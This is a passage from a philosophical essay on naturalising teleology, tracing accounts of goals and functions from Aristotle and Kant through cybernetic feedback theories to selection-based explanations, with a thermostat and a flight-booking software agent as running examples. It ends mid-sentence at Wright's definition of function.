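# Naturalising Teleology: What It Takes for a Material System, Living or Artificial, to Have Real Goals

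## What it means for a material system to have a goal, and how the question arose from Aristotle to Kant

Teleology is the explanation of something by the goal, purpose or function it serves. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in the eighteenth century from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end. People often say, for example, that a woman walks to stay healthy, a knife is sharp so that it can cut, or a plant sends its roots down to reach water. Physicists instead explain later states by earlier ones, without referring to purposes. To naturalise teleology is to explain how ordinary matter, obeying ordinary causal laws and with an ordinary past, can have goals and functions, without appealing to causes or entities foreign to the natural sciences. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether anyone has managed this, and about which things have goals.

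### Five cases

A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than its setting, and off when the room has warmed up. A candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick and feeds the flame, so burning supplies the conditions for more burning. A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short straight runs with random tumbles between them. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar around it is rising, which carries it, on average, towards the sugar. A software agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites and other tools. When its user tells it to book a flight, it searches, compares fares and fills in forms, and if one airline's site rejects the payment card, it tries another airline.

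A goal is a state that the activity of a whole system aims at, whether or not the system reaches it. A function belongs to a part or trait and is what that part or trait is for. A thermostat's goal, if it has one, is a room at 20 degrees, while the function of the metal strip inside it is to register the temperature. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), holds that a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system. Other philosophers deny this and say that a function explains why the part exists.

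Two features of behaviour usually prompt talk of goals. Persistence is returning to a course towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. A marble in a bowl appears to have both, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim and rolls back after a nudge. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, separates such cases with a term from the mathematics of dynamic systems. An attractor is a set of states in which a system tends to end up from many different starting conditions. The bottom of the bowl and the home loft of a travelling pigeon are both attractors, but the pigeon adjusts its flight when the wind throws it off course, while gravity and the slope of the bowl bring the marble back without any adjustment on its part. Whether "adjusting" can be defined precisely became a central problem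 for the theorists who, from the 1940s on, explained goals by feedback.

If the thermostat has a goal, the goal is at least derived, meaning that a maker or user gave it to the thermostat. The manufacturer built the device to respond to the dial, and the householder turned the dial. An intrinsic goal belongs to a system because of what the system is or does. The bacterium is the usual candidate, since nobody set it to look for sugar. A goal can also be observer-relative, which means true of a thing only in relation to people who describe or use it in a certain way. Saying that the marble "wants" to reach the bottom is a handy way of predicting its motion, but the marble would have no goal if nobody viewed it that way. A derived goal depends less on observers, since it remains true that somebody turned the dial even when no one is looking.

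*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) defines a thing as intrinsically goal-directed if its directedness, or its capacity for it, is part of its nature, even if something outside the thing caused it to exist. A television set fails this test, but a plant may pass it, and would still pass if God had created plants. So a thing with a maker may have more than derived goals, and the fact that engineers built the software agent does not settle whether the flight is the agent's own goal or only the traveller's.

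### Three puzzles

A goal lies in the future, yet it seems to explain what happens now. The seat on Friday's plane explains why the agent is filling in a form on Monday. If this explanation is causal, a later event produces an earlier one. Tugby reports a suggestion that this objection goes back to Spinoza's *Ethics* of 1677, and thinks it rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting and never cut anything, so the function cannot depend on a future cutting. Kodaj uses the same point to argue that goals are not future causes. If they were, every goal-directed process would have to succeed, because an event that never happens causes nothing. But an accident can end the development of a three-month-old foetus, and if that development had a goal before the accident, the goal never came about. The merely possible birth could not have caused the development either.

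Backward causation is therefore a poor theory of goals, but without it we still need to say what present fact explains goal-directed behaviour. For human action, the obvious candidate is a present desire or intention. Capraru points out that a naturalist cannot stop there, because minds are part of nature and their purposes need naturalising too.

A related puzzle concerns goals whose object does not exist or never comes about. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, and most fire alarms never have a dangerous fire to warn of. The agent may spend an hour looking for a seat on a flight that the airline has cancelled. Aiming at something apparently requires only the thing that aims to exist, whereas ordinary physical relations, such as pushing something or lying two metres from it, require both things to exist.

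Goals also set a standard by which activity succeeds or fails, which philosophers call normativity. If the agent books the flight for the wrong month, it has made a mistake, but if the marble stops halfway down against a crumb, nothing has gone wrong. The laws of physics cover both events and contain no term for failure. Kodaj uses normativity to argue against philosophers who find a goal in every causal power, since an electron repels other electrons but cannot do so better or worse. Tugby requires theories of function to account for normativity by distinguishing a part that malfunctions from one that never had the function.

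One reply uses a weaker notion of a norm. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whom Capraru follows here, counts as a norm any measure from which a thing can depart, such as a numerical average. A naturalist can accept norms of this kind, but they are not enough by themselves, since a man taller than average has departed from a norm without failing at anything. Capraru looks for what is missing in a thing's causal history. A heart ought to pump, in this weak sense, because the pumping of earlier hearts is part of the reason it exists.

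### Three requirements and two readings of each

Accounts of goals respond to these puzzles by setting requirements. A composition requirement concerns what a system with a goal is made of, a causal requirement concerns how the goal brings about behaviour, and a history requirement concerns how the goal arose. Each has a weak reading, which rules out little beyond the supernatural, and a strong reading, which demands a particular composition, causal role or history.

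| Requirement | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Whatever has a goal consists of physical matter | It consists of matter with a special organisation, as in living things |
| Causal | Goals work through ordinary causes that run from past to future | Goals work through one particular causal organisation |
| History | Goals arose by natural processes | Goals arose by a past process of selection or learning |

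This classification is meant for comparing accounts. Their proponents do not use it, and some accounts fit in more than one row.

Almost any machine passes on the weak readings. People built the thermostat in a factory from metal and plastic, and it works by ordinary electrical causes. The software agent, the flame and the marble also pass. The weak readings exclude ghosts, vital forces and causes that act from the future, but none of the five cases.

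The dispute is therefore about the strong readings, which give conflicting answers about which systems have goals. If goals require living matter, only the bacterium has one. If they require a mechanism that corrects deviations, the thermostat also has one, but the marble does not. If they require a history of selection or learning, the thermostat probably doesn't qualify, but the agent may, because its language model was trained. Whether naturalism requires any of these readings is a separate question.

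### Aristotle's natural things and artefacts

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle treated goals as part of what a student of nature had to know. His four causes are easier to follow if a cause is taken as an answer to the question "why?", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* recommends. The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze, and its formal cause is the shape. The efficient cause, the source of the change, is the art of bronze-casting. The final cause is the statue itself, for the sake of which someone prepares the mould and pours the metal.

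Aristotle names the art, rather than the artisan, as the most accurate efficient cause of a production. This lets him describe the production by its end without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires, and then describe nature in the same way. In the *Physics*, he observes that swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without inquiry or deliberation. He adds that "art does not deliberate" either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature.

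Ships and trees differ in where their source of change lies. Animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire have a source of motion and rest within themselves, while a bed or a coat has none. A dropped bed falls because of what it is made of, not because it is a bed. Antiphon had remarked that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, and he concluded that a thing's real nature is its material. Aristotle used the same example to argue that form has the better claim to be the nature of living things, because they pass their form to their offspring. Human beings beget human beings, but beds do not beget beds.

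Aristotle denies that artefacts have an inner source of change or the source of their own production, and he does not separate the two claims. Beds and coats are easy cases because they stay still. But a thermostat starts and stops a heater, and a software agent can work for hours without human intervention. The two claims need to be separated for such machines, because the agent arguably has something like an inner source of change, although it certainly did not produce itself.

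Aristotle argued that animals' teeth grow for an end, against opponents who saw no ends in nature. He gives their case at length. Rain makes corn grow, but it falls because vapour rises and cools, not in order to make the corn grow. Likewise, they say, sharp front teeth and broad molars may come up by necessity, and the animals whose parts happened to fit survived while the rest perished, like the oxen with human faces that Empedocles imagined. Aristotle replies that teeth come up in this arrangement always or nearly always, whereas the products of chance never occur so regularly. Since things come about either by coincidence or for an end, he concludes that teeth come about for an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an inference to the best explanation, not as a proof. The fact to be explained is the regular match between the teeth an animal grows and the food it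 has to eat.

The argument still has gaps. Aristotle gives frequent winter rain as an example of something too regular to be chance. If things happen either by chance or for an end, winter rain should fall for an end, but rain was his opponent's plainest case of mere necessity. Aristotle also overlooks the possibility that survivors pass their teeth on to their young, so that a regular match between teeth and their function can build up without any end producing it. The opponent in his text describes survival but doesn't mention inheritance.

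Aristotle does better with the three puzzles. The form that a seedling will attain already exists in the parent plant, so what begins the process is the same in kind as what completes it, and no future state has to act on the present. Natural processes reach their ends "if there is no impediment", so a goal can exist and go unmet. Monstrous births are failures in the same sense as a grammarian's slip or a doctor's wrong dose. The standard for judging them failures comes from the assumption that an end is a good, which the mechanists later refused to accept. Aristotle criticises a poet for calling death the end for which a man was born, because he thinks the last stage of a process is its end only if it is also the best.

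In the terms of the table, Aristotle sets a strong causal requirement, that the source of change be internal, and his idea that like begets like comes close to a strong history requirement. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, argue that the division between natural things and artefacts has misled the subject for some 2,300 years. They find a hammer's purpose easy to explain, since it comes from the smith's intention to drive nails, but find it mysterious that an inner nature could move an oak towards its mature form. They connect this inner nature to the vital forces of later biology.

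They also find a tension within Aristotle's own system. He believed that shellfish arise from earth, water and warmth, with no parent to hand on a form. If whole species regularly arise this way, either they are not natural or natural ends do not require an inner form. James Lennox thinks Aristotle could accommodate occasional cases, but that regular ones would count against him. Since no animal does arise this way, the example is more of a problem for Aristotle's biology than for the idea that organisms have ends of their own. The charge of mystery is more serious, and seventeenth-century critics pressed it forcefully.

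### The mechanists' objection

In *The New Organon* (1620), Bacon argued that final causes have more to do with human nature than with the universe. Even when the human mind reaches the most general principles of nature, which have no further cause, it keeps looking for one and settles on something familiar, purposes like its own. Bacon wrote that final causes corrupt the sciences, except those that deal with human action. Descartes, whom Kodaj quotes, called them useless in physics.

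Hobbes made a different complaint, that explanations by ends are empty. In *Of Darkness from Vain Philosophy and Fabulous Traditions*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he describes how the Aristotelians of the universities explain why heavy bodies fall. They say that the bodies are heavy, and they define heaviness as an endeavour to go to the centre of the earth. Hobbes argues that this makes things sink because they endeavour to be below, which amounts to saying that "bodies descend, or ascend, because they do". He adds that it treats stones and metals as if they had desires, a line that critics of teleology still quote.

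The joke about desires does not apply to Aristotle, who kept desires out of his account of nature. Kodaj defends natural ends in general in a similar way, arguing that people who believe a foetus has an end do not suppose it is making plans. The charge that such explanations are empty is harder to answer. A physicist can use gravity, friction and the curve of the bowl to calculate when the marble will stop, and saying that it seeks the bottom adds nothing to the calculation. To answer Hobbes, an account of goals has to identify the goal by something more than the behaviour that the goal is meant to explain.

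In the same chapter Hobbes asserts the weak composition requirement in its broadest form. He holds that only bodies exist, and that anything without length, breadth and depth is nothing. This creates a difficulty that Bacon had avoided by setting human action aside. If people have purposes, and people are bodies in motion, then some bodies in motion have purposes. A materialist must then explain which ones do, and why a man who walks downhill to the market is among them when a stone that rolls down the same hill is not. Hobbes's materialism makes this question unavoidable, but his mockery of the Aristotelians does not answer it.

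The rejection of final causes was also less complete than the usual account suggests. Tugby notes that some historians think their colleagues have exaggerated it, and life scientists never stopped talking about functions. In the 1960s, biologists asked what the thymus is for, and the answers led to important work on immunity and on the rejection of transplanted organs. According to Tugby, recent philosophers who say that science can do without teleology typically mean only that a scientist could in principle restate every claim about goals or functions in mechanistic terms. Defending this view requires showing how to restate those claims.

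### Kant's natural purpose

Living things were the hardest case for the mechanists, and Kant took them up in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). *Teleology and the Organism* (Gambarotto and Nahas, 2022) sets out his argument and the two traditions that grew from it. Kant begins by observing that nature, as mere mechanism, could have arranged a bird's matter in a thousand other ways without arriving at its unity of form and function. Similarly, someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a desert island will infer that another person has been there. The hexagon is a purpose, because an idea of the figure guided the hand that drew it, but it is a product of art. A natural purpose, for Kant, must also be "cause and effect of itself".

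Kant's example is a tree, which produces itself in three respects. It generates other trees and so continues its species, it grows, and its parts preserve one another, since the leaves depend on the rest of the tree and it depends on them. No effect here comes before its cause, because the leaves feed the trunk this summer and the trunk bears new leaves next spring. A clock has only half of what is needed. Its parts are there for the sake of the whole, as an organism's are, but it does not make other clocks or repair itself after damage. A candle flame comes close, because it helps to keep itself burning by melting its own fuel, but it makes neither the wax nor the wick.

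Kant thus distinguished organisms from machines by their causal organisation, but he denied that this description amounted to knowledge of nature. He did so because he recognised only two kinds of causality. One was mechanism, which he took to be the only real causality in nature. The other was causality through ends, in which a rational mind's idea of a result brings that result about. Organisms seemed too well ordered to be explained by mechanism, and explaining them through ends would have put a supernatural mind behind them. Kant could say only that their self-organisation was "not analogous with any causality that we know".

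Kant's view drew on Wolff and his fellow metaphysician Alexander Baumgarten, who had equated purposes with intentions and taken God to be the one who intends. Kant kept this equation, but the limits he had set on knowledge ruled out any appeal to God in natural science. He therefore placed purpose outside the science, as what he called a regulative principle, a rule for conducting research. An investigator must study an organism as if its parts had purposes, because otherwise there would be no way to approach it as an organised thing. The investigator must then use that assumption to look for mechanisms, without presenting the purposes as an explanation. Kant thought this guide indispensable, and wrote that it would be absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no design had ordered.

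Later readers have drawn opposite lessons from Kant. On the heuristic reading, which most philosophers of biology follow, Kant was right to treat purpose as an aid to research, but Darwin gave the kind of explanation of organisms that Kant had thought no Newton could give. Purpose is then a manner of speaking that biologists can replace with talk of natural selection. The realist reading, which Gambarotto and Nahas call naturalistic, begins with Schelling, who insisted in 1797 that organisms appear purposive because they are. Hegel counted the distinction between internal and external purpose among Kant's great services to philosophy. This tradition continues today in the idea of closure of constraints, an organisation in which the structures that channel energy and matter depend on one another for their upkeep.

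Gambarotto and Nahas want biologists to take the realist option more seriously, though they grant that it is a minority position and that nobody has yet settled how to turn it into an acceptable scientific theory. In their view, natural selection rules out intelligent design but leaves open whether organisms have purposes of their own. That seems right. Much of Kant's case for treating purpose as only a guide to studying organisms depended on equating purpose with intention, and a realist can reject that equation. But the realist still has to identify a kind of causality, already accepted in the sciences, by which the parts of a thing produce and maintain one another, which Kant could not do.

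## 1943 to the 1990s: goals as feedback and self-correcting behaviour

Kant could find no causality in nature by which an effect supports its own cause, but by the 1940s engineers relied on something close to it. In a feedback device, the result of an action returns as a signal that alters what the device does next. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used such devices to define purpose for both machines and animals. The paper, written by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Feedback falls short of Kant's natural purpose, since a thermostat corrects a room's temperature but does not build or repair its own parts. It appealed because it let a goal guide behaviour through ordinary physical causes.

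### Purpose as control by error

The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The predictor was meant to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by defining behaviour as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that someone can detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside, as when somebody throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition, such as a torpedo's contact with a ship, in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

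Not every machine behaves purposefully. People design a roulette wheel precisely so that its behaviour has no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands move towards no final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. In the paper's terms, a target-seeking torpedo is intrinsically purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it performs.

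In the paper, purposeful behaviour is "teleological" when negative feedback controls it. Negative feedback opposes departures from the goal, whereas positive feedback adds to what a device is already doing. At each moment the error, the gap between the present state and the goal, determines what the device does next. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it, but a cat predicts where a mouse will be and runs there. Some purposeful acts have no feedback while they last, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick for the snake's eyes and nerves to correct.

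Feedback can also make a machine miss its goal. If the machine corrects too strongly, it overshoots, meets a larger error on the other side, and swings more and more widely. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients moved this way, and Rosenblueth immediately named a tremor that often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such patients look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings further and further and the water spills. The 1943 paper therefore proposed that the cerebellum controls the feedback in voluntary movement. This explanation by ends led to a hypothesis that physiologists could test, contrary to Hobbes's complaint that such explanations are empty.

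Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored what a thing contains. Animals consist largely of proteins and water-based solutions, while machines are mostly metal, but they found the same broad classes of behaviour in both. They therefore set no strong requirement on what a purposeful system must be made of. Nahas traces this approach to American psychologists and philosophers who had already defined purpose by outward behaviour, among them Edward Tolman and Ralph Barton Perry, whom Wiener knew from Harvard. Perry had discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor in connection with purpose in 1917.

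### A thermostat step by step

Suppose that a thermostat's dial stands at 20 degrees and the air outside is at 10. Every ten minutes the device compares the room with the dial. If the room is below 20, the heater runs for the next ten minutes, and otherwise it stays off. During those ten minutes the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside, and a running heater adds 2 degrees. If T is the present temperature, and h is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, the next temperature is:

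T − 0.1 × (T − 10) + 2h

A room that starts at 17 degrees therefore loses 0.7, gains 2 and reaches 18.3. To test for persistence, suppose also that somebody opens a window between minutes 40 and 50, so the room loses an extra 3 degrees.

| Minute | Room temperature | Error (dial minus room) | Heater for the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | On |
| 10 | 18.3 | 1.7 | On |
| 20 | 19.5 | 0.5 | On |
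| 30 | 20.5 | −0.5 | Off |
| 40 | 19.5 | 0.5 | On (window open) |
| 50 | 17.5 | 2.5 | On |
| 60 | 18.8 | 1.2 | On |
| 70 | 19.9 | 0.1 | On |
| 80 | 20.9 | −0.9 | Off |

Each row is calculated from the row above it, the outside air, the window and the rule for the heater, and never from a later row. The number 20 enters every decision as the dial's current setting, not as a future temperature. That setting can therefore explain what the heater does even if the room never reaches the goal. If the heater added only half a degree every ten minutes, for example, the room would settle at 15, and the heater would stay on because the dial was set to 20.

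Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness, as they defined it, was "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas thinks they most likely assigned causes to the study of a thing's inner workings and purposes to the study of its outward behaviour, so that the question of backward causation could not arise. The thermostat supports a better answer, because the behaviour that people had expected a future state to explain has a present cause. But that cause is a setting inside the device, and the paper's method did not cover inner workings.

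### Taylor's objections and the missing target

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacks the 1943 paper's definitions in detail in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He notes that, under these definitions, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also points out that the paper never defines "correlation", and that in the ordinary sense any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated. The definitions therefore attribute goals to too many things. A clock that runs down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite correlation in time with the new year, and its own spring supplies the energy, but nobody thinks it was aiming at the new year.

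In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper but offered no account of purpose of his own. According to Nahas, they also revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. With this concession, the class of purposeful things included some that correct no errors, since a compass needle swings back to north much as a pendulum swings back to the vertical. Only the narrower class of feedback systems still distinguished a torpedo from a pendulum.

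Taylor responded with an account based on belief and desire, in a broad sense of both words. If a chair collapses under a man, he believed in this sense that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His account suits human action, but it is open to Capraru's objection that minds need naturalising too.

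The 1943 definition also has difficulty with goals whose object does not exist. A man may search a drawer for matches that are not there, and a torpedo may circle in an empty sea, but neither can reach a correlation with a missing object. A missing object also cannot send out signals, yet the paper says that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time.

The most promising repair is to locate the goal inside the seeker, as the reference value towards which a feedback device corrects, such as the dial's 20 degrees. A torpedo that homes on noise may steer until the sound is equally loud on its left and right sides, and its guidance system is the same whether or not a ship is near. This explains how a search can go on without a target, but it gives up the attempt to define purpose from the outside, since two torpedoes on the same course through an empty sea may differ only in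 their inner settings. It also leaves the object of the search uncertain, because the reference value is equal loudness, whatever makes the noise. If a decoy makes the right noise, the torpedo heads for it and corrects every error on the way, although the crew that fired it would say that it had missed.

### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

Other philosophers and scientists looked for a definition that did not depend on any particular mechanism. Richard Braithwaite's 1947 concept of plasticity concerned the range of circumstances in which an activity still reaches the same end, often by different chains of causes. Kodaj later built a definition of natural ends on this idea.

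Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) added that the behaviour must match its circumstances. When a gun automatically tracks an aircraft, the aircraft's earlier position affects, by separate routes, both where the aircraft is now and where the gun is pointing. If the earlier position had been different, both would have been different, and the shell would still have hit. Sommerhoff called this relation directive correlation. It depends on what would have happened in other circumstances as well as on the shot succeeding.

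The most influential version came from the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, and Bedau examines it closely in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, a paper from the early 1990s. Nagel required a goal-directed system to show both plasticity, meaning that it can reach its goal by different routes, and persistence, meaning that it keeps to its goal despite disturbances. One of his examples is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. Plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and Lee and McShea have since proposed numerical measures of them.

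A pendulum that friction brings to rest passes both tests, as does the marble in its bowl. Nagel saw that if every return to equilibrium were goal-directed, nearly every process would be, and the concept would be superfluous. Following Sommerhoff, he therefore required the variables that control the system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others.

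A steam engine with a Watt governor illustrates the condition. As the engine speeds up, weights on hinged arms spin faster and swing outwards, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. In a pendulum, by contrast, the laws of physics fix the pull on the bob once its displacement is set. For a small displacement x, gravity accelerates the bob back towards the vertical at roughly (g/L) × x, where g is the strength of gravity and L is the length of the string.

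Bedau argues that every reading of the condition either admits systems without goals or excludes systems that have them. If it requires only two independent variables, it admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the local temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, it admits a steel bob above a magnet, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes mammals, whose kidneys and muscles respond separately to the water in their blood. Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing forces excludes most real goal-directed systems, because they work by matching the restoring forces to the disturbing ones.

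Nagel's final version, in 1977, allowed this match as long as the system itself brings it about, as an engine does when its governor is connected. Bedau replies that a bowl does the same for a marble. The match depends on the structure of the system, because nothing would return the marble to its resting place if the bowl shattered. Bedau also argues that complexity does not help, since a pendulum whose rubber band changes length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge is no closer to having a goal.

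These objections work against Nagel, who defined goals by outward behaviour. Bedau adds in a note that definitions based on an internal feedback loop face the same difficulties, but this is less clear. The pendulum formula resembles error correction, because the pull grows with the distance from the resting position. But the energy that returns the bob came from the push that displaced it. When a heavy load slows an engine with a governor, the governor's arms drop and open the valve, and steam from the boiler restores the speed. The error serves as a signal that releases energy from another source. The 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour already suggested this requirement, and it excludes the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums, because displacing them releases no energy from another source.

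Some natural cycles are harder to exclude. Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the weathering of rock slowly removes it. When the planet warms, weathering removes the gas faster, and the planet cools again over hundreds of thousands of years. This is negative feedback, and sunlight supplies much of the energy, but few people would say that the Earth aims at a mild climate. Someone who explains goals as feedback can accept that the Earth has this goal in a thin sense, or look for a further condition.

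### Bedau's value condition

Bedau proposes that the missing condition is value. A marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. Bedau imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a real marble and bowl to measure how steady a surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but its movement is now for something. Bedau takes value to be necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he adds that the value condition may be met if someone believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value.

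Bedau's imagined cases are not enough to support his conclusion. In the creature's organ, the marble acquires a function because it contributes to something a larger system does. But the goal of staying upright belongs to the creature, and the example assumes that the creature already has it. People also have goals that are bad for them, such as drinking themselves to death. Bedau can count this as a goal only by appealing to what the person believes or intends, which brings back the mental states that a naturalist was hoping to explain.

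Whether the condition is naturalistic depends on what "good for" means. In Bedau's sense, water is good for a plant because the plant has interests, such as survival, that do not depend on anyone else's preferences. A vortex in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but it has no interests, so the water is not good for it. Bedau argues that this kind of goodness is not moral goodness, and that people can discover by ordinary investigation whether a plant is flourishing.

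That is plausible, but it does not explain why the plant has an interest in continuing and the vortex does not. Bedau says that explaining this requires a theory of value, which he does not supply. If the answer is that the plant has survival as a goal, the account is circular. Bedau replies that two concepts can clarify each other even if neither is more basic. That is true, but someone who wants to know how goals arise from physical causes would learn only that interests arise along with them. The value condition is compatible with naturalism, but it does not naturalise goals until someone explains interests without relying on goals. Bedau concedes that his suggestion "might turn its back on naturalism".

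### Jonas and the owner of the goal

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of biology, had already argued in 1952 that feedback devices have no interest in what they do. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) reconstructs his argument. If a pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. If a regulator that connects sensors to the steering replaces the pilot, it is one more mechanical part, as subject to decay as the others, and Jonas sees no reason why the purpose should pass to the torpedo as a whole. An animal is different because it has to keep drawing on its surroundings to stay alive, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". Feedback may be necessary for an animal's purposes, but it does not explain why anything matters to the animal.

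The point about instruments is weak, because a conscripted pilot is also an instrument of other people's purposes and still has goals. Wiener and his colleagues could add that a torpedo turns because of its own error signal, even if its designers are dead. In the 1943 sense its purpose is intrinsic, because the correction is part of its performance. But "intrinsic" in this sense describes only where the steering takes place, so the torpedo may still have no goal except the one its designers gave it.

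A better reply addresses Jonas's claim about need. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, described an organism as a mechanism whose fundamental task is to keep itself alive. He built a machine, the homeostat, that changed its own connections until certain quantities returned to their limits. On this view, an animal's needs are the limits within which its temperature, blood sugar and other quantities must stay for it to survive, and hunger is an error signal. The control theorist William Powers blamed the failure of cybernetics in psychology partly on a poor machine analogy. A thermostat's owner sets its target with an external dial, whereas a person's targets, or reference values, are internal. Some feedback loops set the reference values for others. For example, a thirsty woman adjusts her grip to lift a glass, and lifts the glass to restore the water in her blood.

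These replies account for much, but not all, of what Jonas meant by need. Ashby compared an organism's vital quantities with readings on a ship's dials, and Nahas objects that keeping those readings within range has nothing to do with the ship's continued existence. The homeostat's existence did not depend on its success either. But the machines that cyberneticians built do not show that nobody could build one whose survival depends on what it regulates.

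Jonas also thought that an observer who knew only physics could never recognise a living individual, and that people can do so because they are alive themselves. If he was right, purposes lie outside natural science, but the torpedo argument does not show this. Sachs accepts Jonas's criticism of cybernetics but rejects this wider conclusion, arguing that a different kind of circular causation, in which a system maintains itself, can explain need.

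### Which end state is the goal

Feedback meets the weak causal requirement, since a present error and a present reference value can guide behaviour towards a state that may never come about. The evidence for a strong requirement that every goal must work through feedback is poor. A snake's strike, for example, is purposeful, but nothing corrects it once it has begun. The biologist Ernst Mayr objected that feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more accurate but does not start it.

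Feedback also does not determine which state is the goal. In the example of the weak heater, the room returns to 15 degrees after every disturbance, so by the tests of persistence and plasticity the goal is 15, although the dial is set to 20. Bedau makes the same point about defective systems in general, which persistently return to the wrong state. A feedback theorist can reply that the device still registers an error at 15 degrees and would not at 20.

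Suppose someone places a candle just close enough to the thermostat to keep its metal strip at 20 degrees while the rest of the house grows cold. The device registers no error, and the heater stays off. The thermostat has failed if its goal was to keep the room at 20 degrees, but succeeded if its goal was to keep the strip at that temperature. Both descriptions fit every cause and movement in the device. People prefer the first because they know why manufacturers make thermostats and householders buy them, but those reasons are facts about the thermostat's history and use, not about its present feedback loop.

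## 1958 to the 2010s: purposes explained by natural selection and learning

The manufacturer's reasons can determine which state is a thermostat's goal, but nobody manufactured *E. coli*. Its ancestors survived partly because of what their parts did, and biologists and philosophers used this history of natural selection to explain how living things can have purposes without a designer.

### Teleonomy and the evolved programme

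The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958. By then, biologists could explain an adaptation such as a fish's swim bladder by natural selection, but talk of what the bladder was for was still disreputable because it seemed to imply that purposes bring about their own fulfilment. Pittendrigh blamed this idea on Aristotle, who had not held it. The new word let biologists describe a process as directed towards an end without implying that the end caused it.

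In 1961 Mayr offered an explanation of how a process could be directed towards an end, which the new word had not provided. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) sets out the mature form of his account. An evolved programme guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint, where it stops. A salmon's homing, for example, ends at the stream where the fish hatched. Mayr mainly used "programme" to mean instructions in DNA. The programme exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. Some programmes are closed, meaning that the animal inherits every instruction, while others are open to what it learns. Mayr denied that evolution as a whole has a goal, because no programme guides it.

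Nagel replied that a knee jerk follows a programme too, yet seems to have no goal. He also objected that people cannot observe the programme, so they must recognise goals in some other way. Okasha answers that the way people recognise a goal may differ from what makes it one. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, raises the more serious problem that Mayr defined a programme as coded information that leads a process "toward a given end", and so used the notion of an end to explain ends. Many molecules affect what a cell does, and Mayr needs a reason to call only some of them instructions. The obvious reason is that natural selection preserved those molecules because of what they led to. But then the explanation rests on selection, which produced the programme.

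### Wright's definition and the heart

Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, illustrates selection with a culture of *E. coli*. A few bacteria multiply within hours into two or three billion. About one in a hundred million carries a chance mutation that protects it against the antibiotic streptomycin, so the culture contains twenty to thirty resistant cells. If an experimenter adds the antibiotic, only these cells survive, and their descendants soon number billions. The experimenter then moves them to a dish without histidine, an amino acid that this strain normally needs. About four cells in a hundred million can grow without it, so about a hundred found new colonies. The probability that both mutations occur together in a single cell is:

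(1 ÷ 10⁸) × (4 ÷ 10⁸) = 4 ÷ 10¹⁶

That is four in ten million billion, but two rounds of selection make such cells common. The protective mutations arise whether or not the bacteria need them, and the antibiotic does not produce them. Almost every cell in the final dish is resistant because resistance kept its ancestors alive. An effect that resistance had in earlier generations explains why the cells have it now, so every cause in the explanation comes before its effect.

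The American philosopher Larry Wright gave explanations of this kind a general form in 1973. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z if:

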